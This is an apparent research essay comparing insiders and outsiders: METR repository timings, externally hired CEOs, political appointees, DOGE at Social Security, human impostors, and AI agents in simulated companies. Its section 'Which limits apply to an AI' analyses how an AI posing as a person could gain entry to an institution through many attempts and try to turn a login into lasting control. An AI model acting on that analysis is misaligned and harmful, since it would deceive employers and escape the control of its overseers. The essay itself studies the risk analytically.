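In METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues made a small comparison of insiders and outsiders doing the same work. They recorded how long the staff who maintain one of METR's code repositories took to resolve five issues (written requests for a fix or a change), then gave issues to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

That range comes from contractor times on four tasks. Kwa and colleagues had six tasks after splitting one issue in two, but two of the six have no contractor time. One of those two was the only long task, which took a maintainer almost four hours.

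| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Difference | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | Usable as it was |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | Needed changes before use |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | Usable, on a slightly different version of the task |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | Usable, with small flaws |

The ratios vary more than threefold, but the extra time the contractor takes is always between about one hour and an hour and a half. This would fit a contractor who spends roughly 80 minutes finding their way around and then works at close to normal speed. If so, the contractor's second issue would go much faster, and a week-long job would take them only slightly longer than it takes a maintainer. But there are only four timings, three of them for five-minute jobs, which isn't enough to rule out that contractors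 are slower at everything.

The contractors also lacked some knowledge that wasn't specific to METR. Some had to look up DVC, a publicly available tool for managing data, or remind themselves what bootstrapping is, which statistics textbooks explain. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of contractors on METR's other tasks and found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25 to 75 percent of the time on short tasks. A maintainer fixing a familiar plot has to do hardly any of this.

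The comparison still matters because METR measures AI against people like these contractors. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person with little context. Three models from 2024 also attempted the repository issues, and contractors' times predicted the models' results better than maintainers' times did. One issue, which called for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes. That time would suggest an easy task for the models, but they failed to complete it in about 30 attempts.

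Those models are long out of date, but the point about units still holds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little context could do in two hours. Based on the four timings, an insider might need only a few minutes.

The machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie drew a more hopeful conclusion for AI agents in a comment on the paper. He took tenfold as a rough estimate of the advantage familiarity gives on a high-context task, one that someone who knows the organization does much faster or better than an equally skilled newcomer. Maintainers gain that familiarity over months of reading code, chats, plans and old bug reports. Companies mostly don't give agents this material, although a model can read it far faster than a person can. Albanie called the unused material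 a "context overhang". He argued that once companies provide it, agents will get most of the benefit that people get from onboarding. He also argued that because long, valuable tasks are often high-context, the length of task that agents can handle will grow faster than one would expect from METR's trend.

Albanie acknowledged that the sample was small and that METR's staff may be unusually good at this sort of work. A larger uncertainty is whether reading the records would give a newcomer the maintainers' speed. The timings show that familiarity helps a great deal on small fixes, but the maintainers had also worked on the code themselves, so a contractor who had read every chat might not have been nearly as fast. If being an outsider adds a fixed 80 minutes to a task, the tenfold figure wouldn't apply to long tasks, though those may well need more context of their own. METR's later time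 horizons don't settle the question, since METR deliberately chooses tasks that need little context.

### The new hire as a yardstick for AI

An agent on its first task in an office is more like a new hire than like a colleague of ten years, but employers usually give new hires things that an agent may not get. A fair comparison would start a person and an agent of similar general skill on the same day, with the same accounts and files. Both could ask the same colleagues questions, and both would be told what was wrong with their finished work and be allowed to remember those corrections.

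In METR's tests, the contractors generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents. But neither has a colleague to ask, and the work ends before either could settle in. In the call-center study, working with better colleagues was enough to cut learning time by more than a third, which suggests how much the tests leave out. A company that gives an agent a login but no one to ask is giving it a harder task than it gives its own recruits.

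Elapsed time is harder to equalize. Bet On It's *Work Experience and Job Performance* describes how industrial psychologists distinguish months of experience from the number of times someone has done a task. Huckman and Pisano counted procedures for this reason. A surgeon who operates five times a week gets about as much practice in ten weeks as one who operates weekly gets in a year. An agent that processes claims a hundred times as fast as a clerk could get through a clerk's first year of claims in a few days, if someone corrected its mistakes equally fast. If the only correction comes from a committee that meets monthly, the agent's speed helps very little.

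The months a new hire takes to become productive overstate how much information they need. New hires spend most of the roughly 167 hours in a working month doing the job, including parts they already know. They also spend long periods waiting. For example, somebody who joins in February may not see the annual budget round until November, though a colleague could explain it over lunch. Windshield installers spend part of their first year practicing manual skills, and star analysts spend part of theirs winning over colleagues. More information would not speed up either process much.

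If the physiotherapist sat in on the purchasing committee's discussion for an hour every month for a year, she would hear about 100,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. That is not a large record, though a model with it in its context window may or may not be able to learn what an insider knows. To get the scanner approved, she only needed to know the chair's usual question about the head of the workshop, which she could have heard at the first meeting.

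## How do outsiders fare when they take charge of an unfamiliar institution?

Someone appointed to run an institution may know as little about it as a new hire, but can give orders. Suppose the physiotherapist had joined the hospital as its director. She could buy the scanner in her first week without consulting anyone, and abolish the purchasing committee too. She might then find that the workshop had nobody free to maintain the scanner, which its head would have told her if she had asked.

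Taking control of an institution, disrupting it and running it well are therefore different things. The director has control if people carry out her orders, and her position gives her most of that control on the first day. She can disrupt the hospital by stopping some of its work, which takes very little knowledge. To run it well, she has to keep it working at least as well as before. Unlike people who hold a post by deception, she can openly ask for help with that, and so could an AI system that an institution's owners put in charge.

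### Chief executives hired from outside

Schepker, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance*, pooled 60 samples from 1972 to 2013, covering 13,578 changes of chief executive. A change lowered company performance in the short term. In the long term, chief executives promoted from within changed strategy less and improved performance, while those hired from outside the company changed strategy more, and on average those changes lowered performance.

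Newer figures show the same pattern. *Yale study shows CEOs picked from within drive higher returns* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) covers five years of appointments at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. Insiders consistently did better, and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, who ran the study, said "It's not even close." But he also points out that boards tend to look for an outside "savior" when the company is in trouble.

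Outsiders tend to inherit weaker companies, so they look bad if researchers compare only results after the appointment. A before-and-after comparison can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a company normally earns 6 percent a year on its assets but earns 1 percent in an unlucky year. The board hires an outsider, and the return goes back to 6 percent, as it might have done under anyone. This is called mean reversion. *Why Companies Choose CEOs from Outside or Within*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Bae, El Ghoul and colleagues, describes their study of 18,340 appointments in 37 countries. Companies often became more profitable after hiring an outsider, particularly if they had been doing badly, but the researchers caution that mean reversion may explain the recovery.

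One solution is to compare companies that were in similar positions beforehand. *CEO selection as risk-taking* (Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,027 changes of chief executive at American public companies between 2006 and 2011. It measured how far each company's return on assets, relative to its industry, moved from its level in the two years before the change. The typical movement was close to zero for both insiders and outsiders, but outsiders' results varied more.

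| Companies compared | Moved by less than 2 points: insiders | Outsiders | Moved by more than 6 points: insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,027 | 45.3% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 39.8% |
| 133 pairs with the same industry, year and earlier performance | 53.3% | 43.6% | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| 326 pairs that were about equally likely to hire an outsider | 42.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 35.6% |

Among all companies, large movements were 12.6 percentage points more common under outsiders. Matching similar companies reduces that difference to between 4.5 and 8 points, so much of it came from the kind of company that hires outsiders. The rest could come from outsiders' ignorance of the company, but it could also arise because boards know less about outside candidates and so misjudge them more often, sometimes hiring a much better chief executive than they expected. Quigley and colleagues also counted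 anyone who had joined in the previous two years as an outsider, so some outsiders would have known the company fairly well.

The average harm from hiring an outsider to run a company is uncertain and may be small. If it is small, one reason may be that companies keep running whoever is in charge. Quigley and colleagues cite research that attributes about a quarter of the variation in companies' performance to their chief executives and a larger share to the companies themselves.

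A chief executive's control has limits too. Ma, Georgakakis and Jonczyk note that outsiders arrive without relationships inside the company, which may keep them from making sweeping changes, and cite evidence that outsiders are less likely than insiders to change strategy after poor performance. The director's authority over the hospital would likewise depend partly on whether senior doctors cooperated.

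### Political appointees

In the US government, presidents choose the heads of many federal bureaus, while career civil servants run others. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the two groups using grades that George W. Bush's administration gave to federal programs. For each program, the budget office and the agency together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its design, planning, management and results, which produced a score out of 100. Lewis had scores for 614 programs run by 245 bureau chiefs.

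Programs under career officials averaged 69.6 points, and those under Senate-confirmed appointees averaged 63.5. Appointees often ran larger and more expensive programs, which may be harder to manage. After allowing for this and other differences, Lewis still found a modest gap of 5 to 6 points, about enough to move a program from the 10th percentile to the 5th.

Experience inside the bureau seems to explain part of the gap. Seventy-one percent of career chiefs had worked in the bureau before running it, compared with 25 percent of Senate-confirmed appointees. Programs scored 4 to 5 points higher under chiefs with that experience. They also scored 2 to 2.5 points higher for every extra ten months the chief had been in charge, although this gain eventually leveled off. Career chiefs had served an average of 38 months, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees.

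Experience in private management or in another federal department made no clear difference. Huckman and Pisano similarly found that surgeons did no better at one hospital after operating more at others. However, Lewis found that chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on the questions about a program's purpose and design. They knew how to explain a program in terms that the budget office would accept, but their programs did not get better results.

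Bush's budget office helped set the scores, though any favoritism would probably have raised his appointees' scores. The estimates for bureau experience and time in charge also became smaller and less certain when Lewis allowed for differences between departments.

Some of the gap may also reflect how presidents choose appointees. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) found that, across 1,016 programs, appointees from the campaign or the party did worse than both other appointees and career officials. An administration may also be willing to let an agency decline. According to *Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies, 2002-2022* (2024), which covers 139 agencies, performance can suffer when an agency's goals conflict with the president's, partly because political leaders choose strategies that damage it. An appointee who knew the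 agency well could carry out such a strategy more thoroughly than one who didn't.

Leaving the top job empty doesn't help either. Piper and Lewis surveyed federal executives in 2020 (*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, 2023). Executives at agencies whose top posts had lacked a confirmed appointee for three or four years rated their agency's performance about one standard deviation lower than executives at agencies with confirmed leaders did. Temporary officials do the work during a vacancy (*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies*, 2026), but Piper and Lewis found that long-term planning suffered. Agencies seem to need a leader with the standing to make lasting commitments.

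### DOGE at Social Security

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025, and Elon Musk led it at first. The order required agency heads to give DOGE full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems, according to *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

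DOGE's team arrived at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, in February 2025. According to *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, a ProPublica investigation (Hager, 2025), a midlevel official named Leland Dudek taped a 20-foot diagram of the agency's computer systems to the wall of the team's office. Akash Bobba, a 21-year-old programmer, traced the connections and asked, "Who would know about this part of the architecture?" But DOGE's leaders had already written their goals on a whiteboard, with finding fraud at the top, and the team stopped consulting the diagram.

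DOGE quickly gained control of the Social Security Administration. Leland Dudek's superiors there put him on leave after he helped DOGE without their knowledge. Within days, the agency's acting head had resigned and Trump had given Dudek the job. DOGE got access to nearly all the agency's databases. About 5,500 of the agency's 57,500 staff left, and Dudek closed the office that was building an online application for benefits, which he says DOGE's lead at the agency told him to do.

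Bobba sorted everyone with a Social Security number by age and found more than 12 million people listed as over 120. Musk published the table with a joke about vampires collecting benefits, and Trump told Congress that the figures showed "probable fraud". Musk was right that the agency listed millions of dead people as living. In 2023, its inspector general had counted nearly 19 million such records for people aged 100 or older, according to a fact check by the television station LEX 18. But Dudek told colleagues, on a recording that ProPublica obtained, that these people were "not in pay status". Brookings' *DOGE is disrupting Social Security* explains that the file dates from 1936 and that computerized death records began only in 1962. Often, a date of death was missing just because nobody had reported the death to the agency.

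This knowledge was explicit rather than tacit. The inspector general had published an audit of the problem, *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), and an analyst at the agency repeatedly explained it to a member of DOGE's team. Agency officials told Hager that Bobba knew the people in the table weren't receiving benefits and had tried to tell Musk. So at least one outsider had learned this, but those in charge did not act on it.

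DOGE may have had a reason to distrust the staff, since officials hiding fraud would also have said nothing was wrong. According to *The Bureaucrat and the Billionaire*, a New York Times investigation, the agency's new chief information officer said DOGE would not trust career civil servants and insisted that Bobba do a separate analysis. But DOGE could have used its access to check whether anyone in the table was receiving money.

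### Misread staff lists and contracts

A list of names led to another error. Three officials told the Associated Press that the Energy Department dismissed up to 350 people on February 13, 2025, at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons (*Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers*, 2025). About 30 percent of the cuts were at the Texas plant where workers reassemble warheads. By late the next night, the acting director had canceled all but 28 of the dismissals, the Associated Press reported.

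Department leaders listed everyone still in a probationary period and dismissed most of them, according to the Washington Post's *How DOGE detonated a crisis at a highly sensitive nuclear weapons agency*. Probationary staff included highly specialized experts who had recently been promoted or had joined from private companies, although the term suggests junior employees. Their supervisors would have known this but had only two hours to appeal. It isn't clear how much of this DOGE decided and how much the department decided.

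The department said it had let go fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative and clerical jobs. In a letter to a senator a week later, the NNSA (2025) put the number at 27 and defended the dismissals on the grounds that these employees' roles had little or no immediate importance for national security. That figure is close to the 28 dismissals that stood, so it doesn't contradict the larger number that the agency first dismissed and then recalled.

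DOGE also had trouble with contracts. Its website claimed savings of $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases by July 2026. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined those claims. DOGE said it calculated the savings on a contract by subtracting the money already committed from the contract's total value. That total is a ceiling, which includes optional work the agency may never order. If a contract allows up to $100 million of work and the agency has committed $40 million, canceling it would count as saving $60 million, even if the agency had planned to spend only $10 million more.

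The auditors found many other problems. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from canceling a contract that supports computer systems at more than 700 military treatment sites. Defense officials had met DOGE and explained what the contract did, and DOGE had agreed to leave it alone, but it kept claiming the savings on its website. In another case, the Air Force cut more than $28 million from a contract, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract to finish the same work.

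Someone new to government could easily mistake a contract's ceiling for its budget. But DOGE also had a motive to exaggerate and didn't answer the auditors' questions, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from ignorance. Some savings were real, since agencies had released $77.8 million of committed funds in 21 contracts that the auditors examined closely.

### Reversals and results

Many of DOGE's quick changes did not last. Of the 679 leases it listed as terminated in March 2025, 415 had disappeared from the list by the following January because the government no longer planned to end them. At Social Security, the White House told Dudek to stop people from filing claims or changing their bank details by phone. Alarmed beneficiaries crowded into field offices. The rules changed about half a dozen times in six weeks and ended up nearly the same as they had been at the start. Dudek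 and his colleagues had already planned a narrower way to stop phone fraud, partly by checking new bank details against a Treasury list of suspicious accounts, but DOGE ignored their plan.

Dudek also canceled and then restored contracts under which Maine automatically reported births and deaths. The New York Times reviewed emails showing that DOGE had ordered the cancellation after Maine's governor clashed with Trump. Ending the contracts would have worsened the agency's death records, whose flaws Musk had complained about.

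A federal judge ordered an end to DOGE's access to sensitive Social Security data, but the Supreme Court later allowed it to resume.

DOGE's defenders say it succeeded. A White House spokesman, quoted in *Just how much has DOGE exaggerated its numbers?*, said it had produced "historic savings" and that officials had carefully checked the figures. Frank Bisignano, who became Social Security commissioner in May 2025, told senior staff that DOGE was helping to improve the agency. The agency says callers now wait much less, but Hager found that its average counts some calls as zero-minute waits when people talk to a chatbot and choose a callback. The White House dismissed Hager's story as the complaints of a disgruntled former employee. Dudek is a self-interested witness who admits leaking to the press, but Hager also interviewed more than 35 other current and former staff.

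The staff wanted change. The agency's core software dates from the early 1980s, and few programmers still understand its more than 60 million lines of code. Several officials had hoped DOGE would modernize it but said it never tried. Benefits continued to go out on time, but that is weak evidence that DOGE could run the agency, because most of the staff who knew how to pay them were still there.

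### How outsiders make up for what they don't know

The simplest remedy is to keep people who know the institution. Lewis cites research on American state governments in which the most accurate revenue forecasts came from agencies that mixed political and career control, with either an appointed director and career staff or a career director and staff who could be dismissed at will. A hospital director who kept the old deputy could ask what the purchasing committee was for before abolishing it.

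Dudek similarly guided DOGE, introducing its members to what he called "the people who get stuff done". But insiders have their own aims. Dudek says that he later worked against DOGE by leaking its plans, and that he made the email canceling Maine's contracts offensive so that the press would notice.

A leader can also order people to explain things. The physiotherapist could only hope that someone would mention the head of the workshop, while a director could require a report on every department that a purchase affects. Authority makes it much easier to obtain knowledge that people can put into words but haven't written down. However, people still may not volunteer what nobody asked about, and the leader may not read the report.

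Many outsiders bring a team they trust, which seems to have helped some of the star analysts who changed banks. A team of outsiders can check what insiders say and carry out orders that the staff might resist, but at first it knows no more about the institution than its leader does.

Replacing the existing staff removes resistance, but the institution also loses what they know. Experienced employees left Social Security in disproportionate numbers because they could most easily retire or find other jobs. When Dudek asked at a meeting who could make it easier to book field-office appointments online, an official answered, "Well, Lee, you just fired that team." New staff at the agency often need at least three years to master a single type of case.

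Outsiders who stay can also learn. Several members of DOGE's team took permanent jobs at Social Security, some as its top technology officials.

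## How far do impostors get with little inside knowledge?

Unlike chief executives and political appointees from outside, impostors have to hide what they don't know. If they still get in and keep their jobs, doing so can't require much inside knowledge.

A fake physiotherapist would know neither physiotherapy nor the hospital that hired him. Not knowing the hospital would hardly matter at first, because colleagues expect to explain it to anyone new. The real physiotherapist had never heard of the head of the workshop either. But not knowing physiotherapy could expose him when somebody asked him to treat a shoulder.

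### Getting hired

Ferdinand Demara was an American deserter with some training as a US Navy medical orderly. In March 1951 he walked into a Canadian naval recruiting office as Joseph Cyr, a real doctor whose credentials he had taken. The Korean War had left the armed forces short of doctors. Braham (2020), in *Ferdinand Waldo (Fred) Demara The Great Impostor*, writes that the navy commissioned him three days later without verifying anything.

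Gert Postel, a former German postal worker, had sat in on two semesters of psychology and sociology lectures and had passed as a doctor for about four months in 1981. While on holiday in August 1982, he telephoned the city health office in Flensburg about a vacancy for deputy public health officer, and the office invited him to come straight over. The interview took 20 to 25 minutes, according to LG Flensburg's *Strafverurteilung wegen Gesetzesverletzungen im Zusammenhang mit Tätigkeiten als "falscher Arzt"* (1985), the regional court judgment that convicted him. The head of the office liked Postel and wrote a few days later to hurry his application along. A senior city official then signed a letter saying that Postel had the right professional and personal qualities, without asking how anyone had established this.

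Employers rely on credentials because testing everything a doctor should know would take too long. Each person who handles an application can assume that someone else has checked it properly. Checks also nearly always come back clean. If one new doctor in 5,000 were an impostor, a hospital that hired 50 doctors a year would encounter one about once a century. When a post has been hard to fill, employers may also worry that checking will lose them the only candidate.

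An impostor must still get through the interview, where confidence helps a lot. The director of a university psychiatric clinic in Kiel recommended hiring Postel after one conversation, in which he came across as very sure of himself but polite and modest.

### Colleagues who filled the gaps

The navy first sent Demara to its hospital in Halifax, where he consulted other medical officers and prescribed penicillin generously. In one story, he told a superior that he needed a simple medical guide for lumber camps, and the superior wrote him one. War History Online's *The “Great Impostor”* repeats the story, but according to Coffee or Die, Demara himself told it to his biographer, Robert Crichton.

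From June 1951 Demara was the only doctor aboard the destroyer *Cayuga*. He had textbooks, antibiotics and an experienced helper in the ship's sick berth attendant, according to the Naval and Military Museum's *The Great Impostor*. His patients were mostly fit young sailors. When the captain had a bad tooth, Demara said he didn't know much dentistry, went to his cabin to read, and then pulled the tooth without trouble, as Legion Magazine's *Playing doctor aboard ship* recounts.

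His surgery on wounded Koreans is the most famous and least certain part of the story. Time's *Medicine*, a report from the period, repeats the navy's publicity about his removing a bullet from beside a man's heart. The museum counts three seriously wounded men, while Braham gives about sixteen and notes that some contemporaries say the operations never took place. A medical officer on another ship apparently thought him a poor doctor rather than an impostor, writing that he "lacked training in medicine and surgery, especially in diagnosis".

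In Flensburg, the head of the office soon noticed that Postel knew little general medicine. Postel blamed the new training rules for doctors and said that psychiatry interested him more. The head found this plausible and gave him less general medicine and more psychiatry, which he was able to fake.

A neurologist who had held clinics at the office for more than 20 years was harder to convince. Postel's remarks about his specialist training could not have been true, and the neurologist told the head so several times. The head disliked him and attributed the warnings to jealousy over fees. The head also tried to create a permanent post for Postel that would have replaced the neurologist's. A psychologist who worked there part-time wrote to the city in alarm, and the official responsible forwarded the letter for someone else to answer.

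The court's figures on Postel's psychiatric work do not establish that he was good at diagnosis. In 34 cases his diagnosis helped lead the authorities to seek a person's provisional confinement, and doctors at the state hospital confirmed 31 of the diagnoses. But the authorities consulted him about people who already seemed dangerous or in danger. If nine in ten of them were seriously ill, he could have scored about as well by calling everyone ill. The figures also leave out anyone he wrongly judged healthy.

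People at Flensburg and on the *Cayuga* thought they were helping a new colleague whose work they needed, and it is more comfortable to correct a beginner than to accuse one of fraud. When Postel finally agreed to go, the head persuaded him to stay a few more weeks to cover the head's leave, reasoning that a bad doctor was better than none.

### How the posts ended

Postel's criminal record is useful because it includes failures, which usually leave little trace. The table lists seven of his attempts.

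| Post | Time in it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee court officer, Bremen, 1978 | A few months | The deception came to light |
| Doctor at a clinic and then a training center, 1981 | About four months in all | He thought a judge had recognized him and turned himself in |
| Army doctor, 1982 | None | An army doctor became suspicious and had his story checked |
| Deputy public health officer, Flensburg, 1982–83 | Six and a half months | He left under pressure from the neurologist |
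| Assistant doctor, Kiel, 1983 | None | The university hired him, but days before he was due to start he lost two identity cards in different names |
| Psychiatric assessor, Berlin, 1994 | Five months | He resigned |
| Senior psychiatrist, Zschadraß, 1995–97 | 20 months | A colleague recognized him from Flensburg |

None of these posts is known to have ended because Postel didn't understand how the institution worked. He lost the job in Flensburg because he was ignorant of medicine, but even there the neurologist only got him to resign. He was exposed because he lost the identity cards.

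Publicity exposed Demara. Shipmates who admired his work told a public affairs officer about it, and Canadian newspapers ran the story, which reached the real Dr. Cyr in New Brunswick. In October 1951, about seven months after Demara joined the navy, the *Cayuga*'s captain received a signal saying that his doctor was an impostor, which he found hard to believe. The navy released Demara quietly, with back pay. He later got a job at a Texas prison using false credentials and lost it after an inmate found an old magazine article about him.

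### Influence and command

Postel had the most power in his last post, as a senior physician at Zschadraß, a psychiatric hospital in Saxony. He also wrote psychiatric reports for courts in guardianship and criminal cases. One patient said he threatened to move her to a secure unit when she questioned her treatment. He was reportedly about to become head of another hospital when the colleague recognized him. In 1999 a court in Leipzig convicted him on 37 counts of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison. The court counted his employers' carelessness and good faith as a mitigating factor because they had made the deception easy.

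By the time he reached Zschadraß, though, Postel had spent about 15 months in medical posts, most of them in or close to psychiatry. He was still unqualified, but he had learned on the job, at other institutions, how doctors talk and what they write in reports. So his post at Zschadraß, his longest and highest, doesn't show how far someone can get with no experience.

Psychiatry may also have suited him because mistakes in it are hard to see. The laboratories that tried to copy the TEA laser, by contrast, could not have bluffed, because it was obvious whether the laser worked.

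Before joining the navy, Demara had posed as a member of a Catholic teaching order in Maine, where he founded a college and got the state to charter it. He left in 1951, offended that the order had not put him in charge. The college later moved to Ohio and became Walsh University. Demara told Crichton that every organization has "loose, unused power lying about", and that the easiest way to pick it up is to start something new rather than compete for an existing position. The college fits that theory, but the order's refusal to let him run it shows how little control he had gained.

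### Remote workers and an intrusion

North Korea has used false identities on a much larger scale. Its IT workers pose as Americans to get remote jobs and send their wages home to support the government. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, a press release from April 2026, describes one scheme that placed workers at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. It used the stolen identities of more than 80 people, brought in more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One American organizer got nine years in prison and another got seven years and eight months. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* reports that a Ukrainian got five years for selling stolen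 identities in another scheme, which reached 40 companies.

Unlike Demara and Postel, who lacked medical skills, these workers usually had the technical skills for their jobs. The only things they didn't know about a company were things it would have explained to any new programmer. They could not appear in person or prove that they lived in the United States, so accomplices in the country made it look as if they lived there.

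Many of the jobs were probably short. Five million dollars spread over 100 companies is $50,000 per company, which a programmer on $120,000 a year would earn in five months. Two smaller schemes described in CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* brought in $1.2 million from almost 70 companies, or about $17,000 per company. These are rough averages, though, and US agencies have reported that individual workers can earn up to $300,000 a year.

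The workers also got access to sensitive data. Over about ten weeks in 2024, one took files from a California defense contractor, including export-controlled technical data. But these cases are about wages and stolen information. Prosecutors don't describe any worker rising to run a department, and workers who had to stay out of sight would have had good reason not to try.

Intruders attacked the British retailer Marks and Spencer in 2025 without getting a job there. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they got in that April through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. The intruders needed technical skill once they were inside, but they could do great damage without being able to run the business, and they had to pass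 as someone else only long enough to get access.

### Frank Abagnale and the missing failures

Frank Abagnale would be the best example if his story were true. He claimed that between the ages of 16 and 21 he passed as an airline pilot, a supervising doctor at a Georgia hospital, a Louisiana government lawyer and a sociology professor, and cashed $2.5 million in bad checks. His book, *Catch Me If You Can*, became a film in 2002.

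New York records show that Frank Abagnale was in a state prison for most of the period from July 1965 to December 1968, when he was 17 to 20. Administrators at the Georgia hospital told a reporter that the night shift he claimed to supervise had not existed. Louisiana's bar association found that he had never taken its exam. His federal conviction was for forging ten airline paychecks worth less than $1,500 in total.

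He did sometimes impersonate people, with less success. Weeks after leaving prison in 1968, he posed as a pilot in Baton Rouge and befriended a minister, who introduced him to university staff. The staff suspected he was lying, the airline confirmed it, and police arrested him within two months of his release.

Famous impostors tend to profit from their fame. Demara sold his story to *Life* magazine, and Postel sold his to newspapers and television and later wrote a book. Both had reason to make themselves sound cleverer and their employers more foolish. Court judgments and company losses are better evidence than memoirs, but they still come only from discovered cases.

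An employer who doubts an applicant usually hires someone else, so many failures leave no record. The North Korean workers may have sent thousands of applications for every hundred jobs they got. Impostors who were never caught are also missing from the record. These cases therefore show that someone with little inside knowledge can enter an institution and stay for months, but not how often such attempts succeed.

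### Which limits apply to an AI

The same gap in the records would make it hard to estimate an AI's chances, because a handful of successful deceptions by AI systems would not show how many attempts had failed. But an AI could make far more attempts than Demara or Postel, so even a low success rate might get it in somewhere.

The difference between access and command matters just as much for an AI agent. A valid login lets it read files and send messages, but doesn't make the staff obey it. The cases of the North Korean workers and the attack on Marks and Spencer suggest that access is enough to take money and data or to stop a business from operating. There is much less evidence that an impostor can turn access into lasting control.

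Human impostors also bring a lifetime of dealing with people. One expert who examined Postel for the Flensburg court found his intelligence average but his command of language above average. Another said his strength was sizing up situations quickly and adapting to them. A language model has learned far more medicine than Postel or Demara knew, but it has never worked in an office. Written material contains a lot about how people behave at work, which may partly make up for this lack of experience, particularly in jobs done by email and chat. The North Korean workers' jobs show how much employment is already like that. Those workers still needed people in the United States to act for them, though, and an AI posing as a person might too.

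An AI might also get less help. Colleagues explained things to Demara and overlooked Postel's mistakes because they took them for doctors who were still learning the job. People might be less patient with software, or might trust it too readily because their employer had approved it. An agent installed by the company doesn't have to pretend to be anyone, and the company gives it a login on the first day.

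## Where do AI agents fail in simulated companies?

An agent with a valid login may still miss the file that matters or misunderstand a colleague's reply. In a real company, it is often hard to tell what went wrong, because nobody knows exactly what the agent could have found out. Researchers therefore build simulated companies, where they know what every file contains and what the right answer is.

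### How a simulated company works

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced TheAgentCompany, a simulated software start-up that other researchers have since reused. It has internal websites for code, shared documents, project tracking and chat. An agent gets a computer, a web browser and a task in plain English, and it can message colleagues. Each colleague is a language model playing a named employee whose written profile gives their job and projects.

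In one task, the agent must complete a tax form. Most of the figures are in the company's files, but two questions are ambiguous, and the agent is supposed to ask the finance director, David Wong, about them. The graders check the answers on the form and whether the agent contacted Wong. About a quarter of the 175 tasks involve a colleague in some way.

Every task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. An agent's score is

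0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available), plus 0.5 if it passed every checkpoint

In one run, an agent had to wrap up a project team's work cycle. It moved the unfinished items to the next cycle (2 of 2 points) and told the people responsible (1 of 1). It then downloaded the code but failed to run a script on it (1 of 2), and never wrote the report or revised it after feedback (0 of 3). It earned four of the eight points, which gave it a score of 25 percent.

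Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models originally tested, completed 24 percent of the tasks and scored 34.4 percent with partial credit, according to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, *TheAgentCompany*. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3 percent and scored 39.3 percent with partial credit.

Agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, although many people would find the engineering harder. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a lot of code is public, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private, so models are trained on few of them. Agents also had trouble using the websites. Some got stuck on the document site because they could not close a welcome message.

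### What better tools change

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the difficulty came from the websites. It adapted the same 175 tasks and ran them in three ways. In the first, agents used a web browser. In the second, they searched a catalog of more than 18,000 tools that each do one thing, such as sending a message to one person. In the third, they received only the few tools that the task required. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, for four of the models.

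| Model | Web browser | Tools it had to search for | Hand-picked tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| o3 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.6 | 22.9 | 38.9 |

These appear to be the latest published scores on TheAgentCompany's tasks, although all four models are more than a year old.

The tools contained no new information about the company, yet o3 completed far more tasks with them, so many of its earlier failures must have come from struggling with web pages. However, a hand-picked set of tools can hint at what a task requires. If it includes a tool for messaging one person, the agent can guess that it should message somebody.

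### Finding the right file

Researchers usually write a task first and then create the files it needs, so an agent has little irrelevant material to search through. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this helps agents. They disguised records donated by a real drug company and used them to rebuild the company as "PharmaCo". An employee's job and the date determine which files he or she can see. Employees in some jobs can see 775 files, only a few of which matter for any one task.

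Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, such as auditing a supplier's change or responding to a regulator. Each expert also picked the files they thought an agent would need for each task. They chose between 7 and 11 files per task, or about 1 percent of what the employee could see in the cases with 775 files.

Three agents, running on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then each did every task eight times, for a total of 192 runs. For each task, an agent had access to everything the employee could see in four runs and to an expert's selection of it in the other four. Graders scored the work against 72 criteria, and the researchers checked the logs to see whether the agent had opened the evidence each criterion required.

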